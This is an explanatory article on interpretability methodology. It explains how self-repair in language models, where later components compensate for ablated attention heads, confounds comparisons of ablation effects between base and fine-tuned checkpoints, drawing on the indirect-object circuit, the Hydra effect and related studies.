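# Self-repair as a confound when ablation effects are compared between a base and a fine-tuned model

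## Ablation, self-repair and comparing two checkpoints

Ablation is a common way to find out what part of a neural network does. Researchers switch the part off and measure how much worse the network performs. In large language models, the measured drop is often smaller than the part's real contribution because later parts compensate for some of the damage, an effect called self-repair. This makes ablation results hard to interpret within one model and harder to compare between two versions of a model, since the amount of repair may differ between them.

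An attention head is one of the small units that make up a language model. Switching it off, or ablating it, may have a smaller effect after fine-tuning (further training on new data) because the tuned model relies on the head less, or because later components compensate more for its absence. Suppose the head adds 2 logits to the right answer's score, relative to a wrong one, in both the base and the tuned checkpoint. (Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words, and a checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights.) If later components make up 0.5 of those logits in the base model and 1.4 in the tuned one, ablation lowers the relative score by 1.5 logits in the base model and 0.6 in the tuned one, even though the head contributes the same amount in both.

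### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each one through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

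Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) add their outputs to the residual stream. A head moves information between tokens. It computes a set of weights, called its attention pattern, over the current token and those before it, and uses them to copy a projection of those tokens' streams into the current token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. MLPs are blocks of neurons that process each token's stream separately.

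After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the stream, and a final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Write r for the final stream, c₀ for the embedding, c₁ to cₙ for the components' outputs, s for the scale by which the normalisation divides, and u for the difference between the unembedding vectors of the right token and a chosen wrong one. Apart from a constant,

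logit difference = u · r / s = u · c₀ / s + u · c₁ / s + … + u · cₙ / s

so the score splits into one term per component. The awkward part is s. It depends on the whole stream, which means that removing one component changes the scale at which all the others count. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore keep s at its value from the intact run when they compute a component's term.

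Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most among the common measures because it is close to linear in the residual stream and is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. Probabilities are not linear in the logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the model started. Two checkpoints usually start from different places, so the same change in a logit can produce a large change in probability in one and a negligible change in the other. The logit difference can fall because the right answer's logit fell or because the wrong answer's rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

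### What to put in a component's place

A component has no off position. Something has to stand where its output was, and researchers mostly choose between three replacements.

- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over some set of reference prompts. It removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share.
- Resample ablation writes the output the component produced on another prompt. That prompt may be unrelated text, or a close match to the original with one fact altered.

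A closely matched prompt gives the most control. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest taking outputs from "The Louvre is in". This changes the landmark but keeps the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location.

Zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, is the easiest method to apply but the hardest to justify. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

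*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while what the paper calls spoofing gives later layers misleading information or puts them into states that never came up in training. Only the harm from deletion is evidence of what the component was for. To keep spoofing small, Li and Janson replace the output with the constant that does the least harm. For the median component of GPT-2 small (a 12-layer model from 2019), on a task of completing sentences with names, the loss under that constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.

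Their loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions, so these percentages do not carry over directly to logit differences. The method also does not remove self-repair, because every later component can still adjust during the search, which therefore favours replacements that the rest of the model handles well.

The choice of replacement matters more in some experiments than in others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that all three replacements gave results within seven points of each other when applied to the components its method had identified as necessary. But when only those components were kept and everything else was replaced, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampling.

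Comparing two checkpoints adds a further problem, because the same ablation rule may be a different intervention in each. A vector of zeros may be close to a head's usual output in the base model but far from it after tuning, and an average taken from the base model may be abnormal in the tuned one. Each checkpoint needs replacements computed from its own activations on the same prompts. Even then, the damage may differ partly because the replacements mislead later layers to different degrees, an effect called spoofing.

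### Total and direct effects

Damage is the clean logit difference minus the logit difference after ablation. It measures a total effect, because later components may respond to the altered output and the final logit difference reflects both the alteration and their responses. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit difference by writing straight to the output, with everything downstream held at its clean value. This is the component's own term, u · c / s, in the sum above.

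Strictly, an ablation removes only the difference between that term and the replacement's term. Rushing and Nanda can ignore this distinction because they resample from unrelated text, where the replacement's contribution is usually close to zero. A mean over similar prompts may still push towards the right answer, so the distinction matters in that case.

For a component near the end of the model, self-repair is its direct effect minus the damage from ablating it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda that uses only the correct token's logit, a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. The repair fraction, self-repair divided by direct effect, is 0.6.

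Heimersheim and Nanda compare the extreme case, a component with a full backup, to an OR gate, where either input is enough. Ablating only one of the two changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Subtracting the ablation damage from the direct effect makes less sense for early components. Many of them contribute almost nothing directly to the answer and matter because later components use their output. The damage from ablating them can be far larger than their direct effect, and the resulting negative value reflects later components' ordinary dependence on them.

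Researchers who report a direct effect also need to state clearly what they held fixed. Wang and colleagues measure direct effects by path patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. Their direct path from a head to the logits bypasses the other attention heads but includes later MLPs, so the measured effect includes any compensation by those MLPs. Rushing and Nanda's direct effect excludes that compensation, so the two measures can give different values for the same head.

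### The indirect-object task

Much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from a single task, identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the correct name in 99.3% of them, with a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

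Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, meaning the subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that is responsible for it. The usual way to test a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour remains. For these ablations they used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. One name always occurs twice in ordinary task sentences, so averages over those would have kept the information that a name is repeated, which the answer depends on.

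Their circuit has 26 attention heads. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Some of the heads detect the repetition, but four other types matter most for self-repair. Heads are labelled by layer and then head number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

- Name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to the earlier names, mostly to the indirect object, and raise the logit of the name they attend to.
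- Negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) attend in the same way but lower the logit of that name.
- Backup name movers, eight heads in all, do little of this copying in the intact model and take it over when researchers ablate the name movers.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers' attention away from the subject.

The S-inhibition heads are an example of the early components just described, since they affect the answer mainly through the name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hedge the prediction, which would limit the training penalty when the model is wrong.

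The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and earlier work is available for comparison. However, the task is narrow, the model is small and old, and a head may play a different role on other text. Rushing and Nanda note that on more general text, some of the backup heads move names without any ablation.

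### Why researchers compare ablation effects across checkpoints

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but normally not its architecture. Some methods update all the weights, while others, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), train a small correction on top of them. In either case, head 9.9 of the base model has a counterpart at the same position in the fine-tuned model. Researchers can ablate both heads and compare the effects, but the two heads may not perform the same function.

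The comparison is meant to show whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or adjusts the strength of existing ones. If the existing mechanisms survive, tools developed on the base model, such as probes or methods of steering particular heads, have a fair chance of working on the fine-tuned model that people use.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning improves mechanisms already present in the base model. It identifies a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The same heads, acting alone in three fine-tuned versions, recovered at least 88% of each version's accuracy. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) puts more emphasis on new mechanisms. It labels heads "emergent" if they appear in the circuit of a model trained further for reasoning but not in that of its base model, and it uses zero ablation to test whether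 they matter.

Fine-tuning can increase or decrease the damage caused by an ablation. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task itself and found that ablating the original groups of heads changed the circuit's logit difference much more after tuning than before. They interpreted this as a sign that the heads had become better at their original functions.

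Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, found the reverse in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. They gave the models prompts containing a false claim, such as that a footballer plays basketball, and measured how often the models followed it. Suppressing the five heads that most favour the prompt's claim lowered that rate by 0.83 in the base version of Gemma, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama. The effects were smaller in the tuned versions. Pandere and colleagues call this a floor effect, since those models seldom follow the false claim even without suppression.

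The floor certainly limits how far the rate can drop in the tuned models. They start from rates between 0.22 and 0.37, and in each family the starting rate is lower than the base model's drop, so a drop of the same size was impossible. Within that limit, the drop would be smaller if the heads contributed less or if the model compensated more for their loss, and the rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

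## Why a changed ablation effect has more than one explanation

The definition of self-repair can be turned into an equation for the damage. Write T for the damage, D for the direct effect and R for self-repair. For a head near the end of the model, and a replacement that adds nothing to the answer,

T = D − R

With the repair fraction r = R / D, the same statement becomes T = D(1 − r). Rushing and Nanda use only the correct token's logit. They first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, so that a shift common to all logits is not counted as repair.

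### Splitting the change between two checkpoints

Call the base model A and the tuned model B. Damage is a product of two factors, D and 1 − r, and the change in any product splits exactly into the change in each factor times the average of the other. That gives

T_B − T_A = (1 − mean r)(D_B − D_A) − (mean D)(r_B − r_A)

where each mean is taken over the two checkpoints. The first term is the part of the change that comes from what the head writes, and the second is the part that comes from how much of it the model makes up. Two invented cases show how far damage can mislead. The first is the earlier example of a head that adds 2 logits in both checkpoints.

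| | D | R | r | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cases, base | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Case 1, tuned | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Case 2, tuned | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

In case 1 the damage falls by 0.9, or 60%. The first term of the split is zero and the second is −2.0 × 0.45 = −0.9, so the whole fall comes from compensation.

Case 2 is worse because the ablation effect stays the same even though the head's direct effect has doubled. The doubling adds 0.5625 × 2.0 = 1.125 to the damage, and the higher repair fraction takes away 3.0 × 0.375 = 1.125.

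Damage alone therefore can't determine both the direct effect and the amount of repair. A damage of 0.6 fits a direct effect of 0.6 with no repair, 2.0 with 70% repair, or 6.0 with 90% repair. For a head near the end of the model, separating the two takes little extra compute, because the intact run gives the direct effect D, and subtracting the damage T from D gives the repair R. The comparison still assumes that the ablation is equally strong in both checkpoints.

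The split is exact, but the sizes of its terms depend on the convention for ordering the changes. In case 2, the direct effect's share is 1.5 if it changes first, at the base model's repair fraction, and 0.75 if the repair fraction changes first. Using the means gives the midpoint, 1.125. The convention makes no difference in case 1, where only one factor changes.

One could also split the change in damage as (D_B − D_A) − (R_B − R_A), which in case 2 gives +2.0 and −2.0. This split treats compensation as unchanged when it restores the same number of logits, while the version with r treats it as unchanged when it restores the same share. The share seems the better baseline, because if a head writes twice as much and everything after it responds in proportion, R doubles without any change in the later weights. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually changed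 the signal in a few important neurons and found that most of the later units they tested responded roughly in proportion. The response leveled off when they pushed the signal beyond its natural range, so a head whose output has grown a great deal might show a lower r for that reason alone.

Averaging repair fractions across prompts can mislead when some direct effects are small. Suppose a head has direct effects of 2.0 and 0.1 logits on two prompts, and the model makes up 0.5 and 0.3 of a logit when the head is ablated. The repair fractions are 0.25 and 3.0, which average 1.6, but the model made up only 0.8 of 2.1 logits in total, or 38%. Rushing and Nanda had this problem with ordinary text, where most heads have a direct effect near zero on most tokens. They kept only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effect and clipped each fraction to between 0 and 1, and they warn that both steps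 change the result considerably. Clipping also breaks the identity. To keep it exact, one can divide the average repair by the average direct effect over the same prompts.

### When all the logits grow

Suppose that fine-tuning only multiplies every logit by 2. The model still ranks all tokens in the same order, but a head with D = 2.0, R = 0.5 and T = 1.5 now has D = 4.0, R = 1.0 and T = 3.0. The damage has doubled, although the head's role in the computation has not changed. Only r stays the same, at 0.25, and the split assigns the entire increase to the direct effect.

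Differences in scale between real checkpoints can be much larger than that. Ahmad and colleagues asked four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models whether factual statements were true, and measured the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". In Mistral-7B the gap was about seven times as large in the tuned model. When they reversed the signal in the neurons that carry most of the verdict, and pushed it further, the strongest compensating neuron they followed ended up adding 3.00 to the verdict in the tuned model and 1.65 in the base model. As a share of the margin destroyed, however, the compensating units restored 8 to 11% in the tuned model and 24 to 25% in the base. Compensation went up or down with tuning depending on the unit of measurement. (Their share is a fraction of the lost margin rather than of the direct effect, so it is not r, but uniform scaling leaves it alone in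 the same way.)

Researchers can instead divide D, R and T by the checkpoint's clean logit difference. This removes a uniform scale, but it makes each head's value depend on all the other components. If one head gets stronger, an unchanged head's share of the total falls.

The repair fraction r can also mislead when the growth is uneven. Rushing and Nanda show that removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every surviving term grows. If a head has a direct effect of 2.0 in a base model whose clean logit difference is 4.0, the surviving terms total 2.0. If ablation raises them by 5%, they reach 2.1, a repair of 0.1. If other components in the tuned model raise the clean logit difference to 12.0, the surviving terms total 10.0, and the same 5% takes them to 10.5, a repair of 0.5. The repair fraction rises from 0.05 to 0.25,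 although neither the head nor any unit that responds to it has changed.

### Which prompts each checkpoint contributes

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, since it makes little sense to look for the source of an ability where the model lacks it. When two checkpoints are compared, this filter alone can produce a difference in the average ablation effect. Suppose ablating a head causes a drop of 1.5 logits on each of 100 easy prompts and 0.2 logits on each of 100 hard ones. The base model answers only the easy prompts correctly, while the tuned model answers all 200 correctly. If each checkpoint is scored on its own correct answers, the average drop is 1.5 logits in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one, even if the head behaves identically in both models on every prompt.

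The obvious fix is to use only prompts that both checkpoints answer correctly. Ahmad and colleagues did this when they compared base and tuned models. They paired each known fact with a false version of it. Their main experiment on the tuned Llama model used 532 of these pairs, but the comparison with the base model used only 240. For Qwen the numbers were 478 and 470, so the restriction barely reduced the sample.

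Comparing the models only on prompts that both answer correctly narrows the question, because it leaves out whatever the tuned model has newly learned to do, which may be where fine-tuning added something. The logit difference can be computed for wrong answers too, so it is better to run both checkpoints on every prompt and report the results separately for prompts that both get right, that only one gets right and that neither gets right. Selecting tokens by the size of the direct effect, as Rushing and Nanda do within single models, raises the same difficulty, because the selected tokens would depend on the checkpoint.

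Giving two checkpoints identical text may not make the comparison fair. Ahmad and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models plain text without the usual chat formatting. This keeps the input the same, but an instruction-tuned model may handle plain text differently from the chat format its developers trained it on.

### Heads that work through later heads

The identity T = D − R counts everything that happens downstream as repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows why this can fail by adding an indirect effect to the total and direct effects. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the component clean and giving the later parts the values they would have had after the ablation. With the final scale fixed, contributions to the logits add up, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The quantity R, counted as self-repair, is therefore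 the indirect effect with its sign reversed.

That label is wrong wherever later parts relay the component's signal instead of compensating for its loss. Write M for the relayed signal that ablation destroys. Then

T = D + M − R

and D − T equals R − M, not R.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Some heads cannot have a direct effect, because only a component working at the final token position can write directly to the prediction. Anything computed at an earlier position has to reach the prediction through at least one attention head. A head that works only at earlier positions therefore has D = 0, and its repair fraction is undefined.

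The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit, which act mainly by steering the name movers, are in much the same position. If one of them has D = 0.1 and M = 1.5, and the model compensates for 0.6, the damage is 1.0. If fine-tuning then raises the relayed signal to 2.5 and the compensation to 1.6, the damage is still 1.0 and D − T is still −0.9, so measuring the direct effect does not help to reveal either change.

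Heads in the middle of the model are easier to misread, because their values can look plausible. A head with D = 1.0, M = 0.5 and R = 0.7 causes damage of 0.8 and appears to have a repair of 0.2. Suppose the tuned model relays less of the head's signal, so that M drops to 0.1 while D and R stay the same. The damage is now 0.4 and the apparent repair is 0.6, which is three times as large even though compensation has not changed. Rushing and Nanda recognise the extreme form of this, in which a head helps the answer but the measured self-repair is negative. They call it downstream breakage and exclude it from their analysis. Breakage can still be present when the measured value is positive, because a positive value shows only that compensation outweighs it.

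### What could have changed

Even a clean measurement of R does not show what kind of compensation occurred. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a component passes a signal u to the output and a later unit adds to it. In one version, the later unit always subtracts whatever the component writes, so the output is zero before and after ablation. In the other, the later unit adds nothing while the component works and supplies u when the component is ablated, so the output is always u. The direct effect is u, the damage is zero and the repair fraction is 1 in both versions, even though the intact models produce different outputs.

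The same ambiguity affects case 1. The head may have a counterweight, a unit that already opposes it in the intact run, which subtracts 0.5 in the base model and 1.4 in the tuned one. Together, the head and the counterweight then add 1.5 logits to an ordinary answer in the base model and only 0.6 in the tuned model. Damage here is misleading about the head but accurately measures what the two contribute together. Alternatively, the head may have a backup that writes nothing in the intact run but, once the head is removed, supplies 0.5 in the base model and 1.4 in the tuned one. The pair then adds 2.0 to ordinary answers in both checkpoints, and fine-tuning has changed only the response to ablation.

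A claim that fine-tuning changed the mechanism could refer to the primary path (what the head reads and writes, and where its output goes), to counterweights, or to backups. A change in any of these can alter the damage that ablation causes.

In real models, counterweights and backups are hard to tell apart. Ahmad and colleagues argue that when a backup seems to switch on, the change is usually the release of existing opposition. In GPT-2 small, they gradually shifted the signal of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, towards its value on a sentence with the names swapped. As the signal weakened, seven of the ten later-layer heads they tested, including several documented backup name movers, contributed steadily more to the correct name. They acknowledge that these measurements do not prove the response is strictly linear, but the results are evidence against a head that stays off until some threshold.

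*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the backups in the same circuit as dormant. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Since their contribution started at 0.57, the backups were already helping the right name a little, so they were neither silent nor, as a group, opposing the answer. The likeliest reading of the two papers together is that the name movers' signal suppresses the backups in the intact model and that removing it lets them contribute more.

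The labels also depend on which heads the researcher chooses to ablate. Gong and colleagues count head 10.0 as one of three primary name movers, whereas Ahmad and colleagues treat only 9.6 and 9.9 as primary and count 10.0 as one of seven heads that counteract those two.

### Which changes make a different circuit

If fine-tuning changes the primary path, for example so that the head copies a different token or different components use its output, few people would object to calling that a different mechanism.

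It is more contested whether a change in counterweights counts as a change in the circuit. Counterweights act on every ordinary prompt, so a description that left them out would predict the wrong logits. Wang and colleagues included the negative name movers in their circuit for the indirect-object task. But a stronger counterweight may be the same unit doing the same thing to a greater degree. If a circuit is defined as a set of components and connections, case 1 involves no new circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis usually needs only to establish whether a component belongs, not the exact size of its effect.

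The argument against counting backup heads as part of a circuit is that they contribute nothing to the behaviour under study. McGrath and colleagues observe that this robustness protects against a kind of failure that never occurs when the model is in use. Gong and colleagues in effect reply that researchers test circuits by ablation, and a circuit without its backups gives the wrong result under that test. They measured how much the logit difference falls when the name movers are ablated, first in the full model and then in a circuit running alone. The two falls differed by 0.47 logits when the circuit had no backups, and by 0.24 after they added eight heads that their search had found. A close match does not prove that a method has found the right heads. Another selection rule reduced the gap to 0.18, but removing the heads it chose reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups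 less well.

Gong and colleagues also prove that backups can be invisible to measurements on the intact model. They construct a case in which two units have the same activation, the same first-order influence on the output and the same effect when ablated alone, but only one of them matters once the primary set is gone. Two checkpoints could therefore match on all of those measurements and still have different backups. The proof doesn't show that this is common, and the 0.57 logits in GPT-2 small suggest that real backups are seldom perfectly hidden.

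Which changes should count depends on the claim. Most comparisons of base and tuned models are meant to explain how the tuned model arrives at its answers. For that purpose, changes to the primary path and the counterweight should both count, because both alter what reaches the output on an ordinary prompt. Whether to call the altered counterweight a new circuit or an old one with different strengths is mostly a question of terminology, provided that the researcher says which unit changed. A changed backup should not count for that purpose, but it matters when someone intends to delete or edit the head, because the backup then determines whether the intervention works.

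Excluding backups is safe only for the prompts tested, though. Some backup name movers contribute to the model's output on other text even when no head is ablated, so fine-tuning that alters them could change the model's behaviour on that text without the comparison showing it.

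## Ablation experiments that found self-repair in a single model

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022 while checking the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. They had identified three name mover heads by path patching, in which replacing each head's output along its direct path to the logits caused a large drop in the logit difference. They then ablated all three heads at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits, though it should have collapsed if these heads were producing the answer.

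The direct path in Wang and colleagues' analysis includes the later MLPs, so the mismatch pointed to other attention heads. To find them, they repeated the path patching in a model whose name movers they had already ablated. Heads that had favoured the right name only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the right name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now favoured it.

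Wang and colleagues counted a newly important head as a backup name mover if it belonged to no other group and changed the logit difference by more than 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Eight heads met these criteria. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend and copy much as the name movers do. Gong and colleagues later found that the direct contribution of 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits after ablation. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. The other two attend mainly to the subject, 11.2 to its first mention and 9.7 to its second.

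Tests on the intact model gave little sign that these heads mattered. A simpler circuit without the backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 logits of the full model's logit difference, while the circuit that included them was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit did badly only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model then had substitutes that the circuit lacked. The larger circuit was also incomplete by this test. In the worst case their search found, removing a set of heads from both left the circuit and the model 3.09 logits apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

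The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. When Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads, the drop was 11% rather than 5%, and the intact model's logit difference was 2.57 rather than 3.56. Because two measurements of one checkpoint can differ by about a factor of two, a comparison between checkpoints needs the same set-up for both.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network at each step. Training this way favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

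### Whole layers in factual recall

A year later, McGrath and colleagues looked for the same effect in a larger model trained without dropout. It was a Chinchilla-family model with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

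They measured the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt, and took the replacement outputs from 15 other prompts. The results varied considerably between replacements, so they relied on averages.

They found that for most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the damage. They had expected the damage to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes what it writes to the output and may also break later layers that depend on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures also correlated poorly, so a ranking of layers by damage would differ from a ranking by direct effect.

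To see where the missing damage went, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation and added up the changes:

compensation = Σ (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The sum runs over all attention and MLP layers downstream of the ablated one. With the final normalisation scale fixed, it equals the direct effect minus the damage, so it is another way to compute R. It also shows which layers responded.

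In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed far more to the leading token. The other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several late MLP layers lower the leading token's logit in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. These layers lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the token was ablated.

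For each ablated attention layer, they fitted a straight line relating compensation to direct effect across all the prompts. The slope was below one at every layer past the 13th, so the repair was incomplete. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer with a direct effect of 2.0 logits would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

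The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it made up. Almost all of the response at layer 23 came from the MLPs, whereas attention layers accounted for much more of it after ablations in early layers. The most predictable compensation in the study was therefore mostly a reduction in erasure, with little takeover by other attention layers.

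The Chinchilla model showed both effects despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout may still strengthen self-repair, which would matter if only one of two checkpoints had been tuned with it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so reward robustness in a similar way.

### Erasure and self-repair in a toy model

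McGrath and colleagues write the toy model introduced earlier as an equation. The component passes on the input signal, so x = u in the intact model, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f is the later unit's contribution. Two choices of f keep y unchanged when ablation sets x to zero: erasure, f = −x, and self-repair, where f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise.

| | f, intact | f, ablated | y, intact | y, ablated |
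|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

The compensation formula above gives u in both rows because it uses only the change in f. A researcher can distinguish the two rows by the starting value of f in the intact run.

Real layers compensate only partly, and a model can do both at once. Giving the two responses adjustable strengths makes the toy model more realistic:

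f = −e·x + b·(u − x)

Here u is the direct effect, e is the strength of erasure, and b is the strength of the backup. The intact output is (1 − e)u and the ablated output is b·u, so the damage is (1 − e − b)u and the repair fraction is e + b.

A repair fraction of 0.7 could therefore come from erasure alone, from a backup alone or from any mixture of the two. Suppose the base model has e = 0.2 and b = 0.5, and fine-tuning changes these to e = 0.5 and b = 0.2. The direct effect, the damage and the repair fraction all stay the same, but the output on an ordinary prompt falls from 0.8u to 0.5u because the later unit now erases more of the component's output. The two models would then have matching ablation results and direct effects even though fine-tuning had changed how the model computes its answer.

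The original self-repair function also supplies the full u after any change in x, however small, which real models don't seem to do. If an intervention halves the component's signal, the output becomes 0.5u + u, or 1.5 times its normal value. McGrath and colleagues describe the compensation they measured as approximately linear, which fits the version with adjustable strengths better than the original function.

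### Single heads on ordinary text

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on The Pile, a large collection of general text, because factual prompts and sentences about two people are a small part of the text a language model processes. They used models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, with 1 million tokens for most of the smaller models and fewer for the rest. In each model, they resample-ablated attention heads one at a time and measured how much the logit of the correct next token changed.

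In Pythia-1B, ablating many of the heads caused less damage than their direct effects predicted. Some of these heads were in the last layer, where only the final normalisation can respond to the ablation because the model runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel. Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern across model sizes and families on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They traced part of the repair to the final normalisation and part to small groups of late neurons that stop counteracting the head once it is ablated.

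Repair was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit noticeably. The amount of repair also varied widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 20.6 and 22.11 looked repaired on average, but on individual tokens the repair ranged from far less than the direct effect to far more. Where it exceeded the direct effect, the correct token's logit rose after the ablation, as though the head had been lowering it.

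The plots showed no clear relation between direct effect and damage for two other heads, 20.14 and 23.1. This is most surprising for 20.14, which has sizeable direct effects on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda think the model may repair them almost completely.

Rushing and Nanda conclude that no simple rule, such as 70% repair for every late head, fits the data. This rules out using the 70% figure from Chinchilla to correct the damage measured for a single head in another model. The two results are compatible, because the Chinchilla figure describes whole layers on prompts of one kind. Rushing and Nanda had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, since removing a head is a smaller disturbance, but the results were not cleaner.

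Some of the scatter may come from the ablation itself. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a standard replacement shifts a component's signal by an amount that depends on the prompt. The same ablation method is then strong on one token and weak on the next, so the repair would vary even if every later unit followed a fixed rule. It is unclear how much of the variation on general text this explains, because their experiments used matched pairs of prompts rather than passages from The Pile.

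### How repair changes with depth

Self-repair occurs mainly in the later layers. Rushing and Nanda found it in many late heads, though the amount varied widely between heads in the same layer. Ablation near the start of a model mostly breaks later layers that depend on the missing output, so the damage tends to exceed the direct effect.

The problem disappears at the very end of the model for the opposite reason. The last few layers have little downstream of them that can respond, so damage and direct effect are close, apart from the effect of normalisation. Repair is easiest to see in between, where a layer writes directly to the answer and several later layers can still respond.

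Whether a head gets repaired depends on its function as well as its position. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that two common types, previous-token heads and induction heads, do not seem to get repaired. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the position after it, and induction heads use that information to continue a sequence that has appeared before. Both mostly provide information for later computation. They suggest that such basic steps have dedicated heads, whereas several heads in different layers can carry a name to the output.

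When a head's ablation effect changes with fine-tuning, that change therefore needs to be compared with the change in similar heads, which are those in the same or a neighbouring layer with direct effects of similar size. They give a better idea of how much an ablation effect shifts when nothing specific has happened to the head in question. The average change over all heads is less suitable because it mixes breakage in the early layers with repair in the late ones.

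### Equal contributions, unequal damage

The amount of repair can differ greatly between related models doing the same task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured it in six Pythia models of increasing size, all trained on the same data in the same order. On the indirect-object task, they zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the answer name, adding heads to the ablated set in order of their direct effect. Because the same number of heads can contribute more in one model than in another, they compared the models at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits in total, interpolating between neighbouring measurements.

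In the 410-million-parameter model, the remaining components and the final normalisation restored about 0.55 logits, so the logit difference ended slightly above its intact value. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained as damage, so the repair was only about 0.12. The repair fractions are roughly 1.1 and 0.24, respectively.

A researcher who looked only at the damage from ablation would conclude that retrieval heads matter in the large model and are useless in the small one, although the ablated heads wrote the same amount to the answer in both. Logit scale does not explain the difference in damage either, because other figures in the paper imply an intact logit difference of about 4 in each model, so 0.5 was a similar share of the total.

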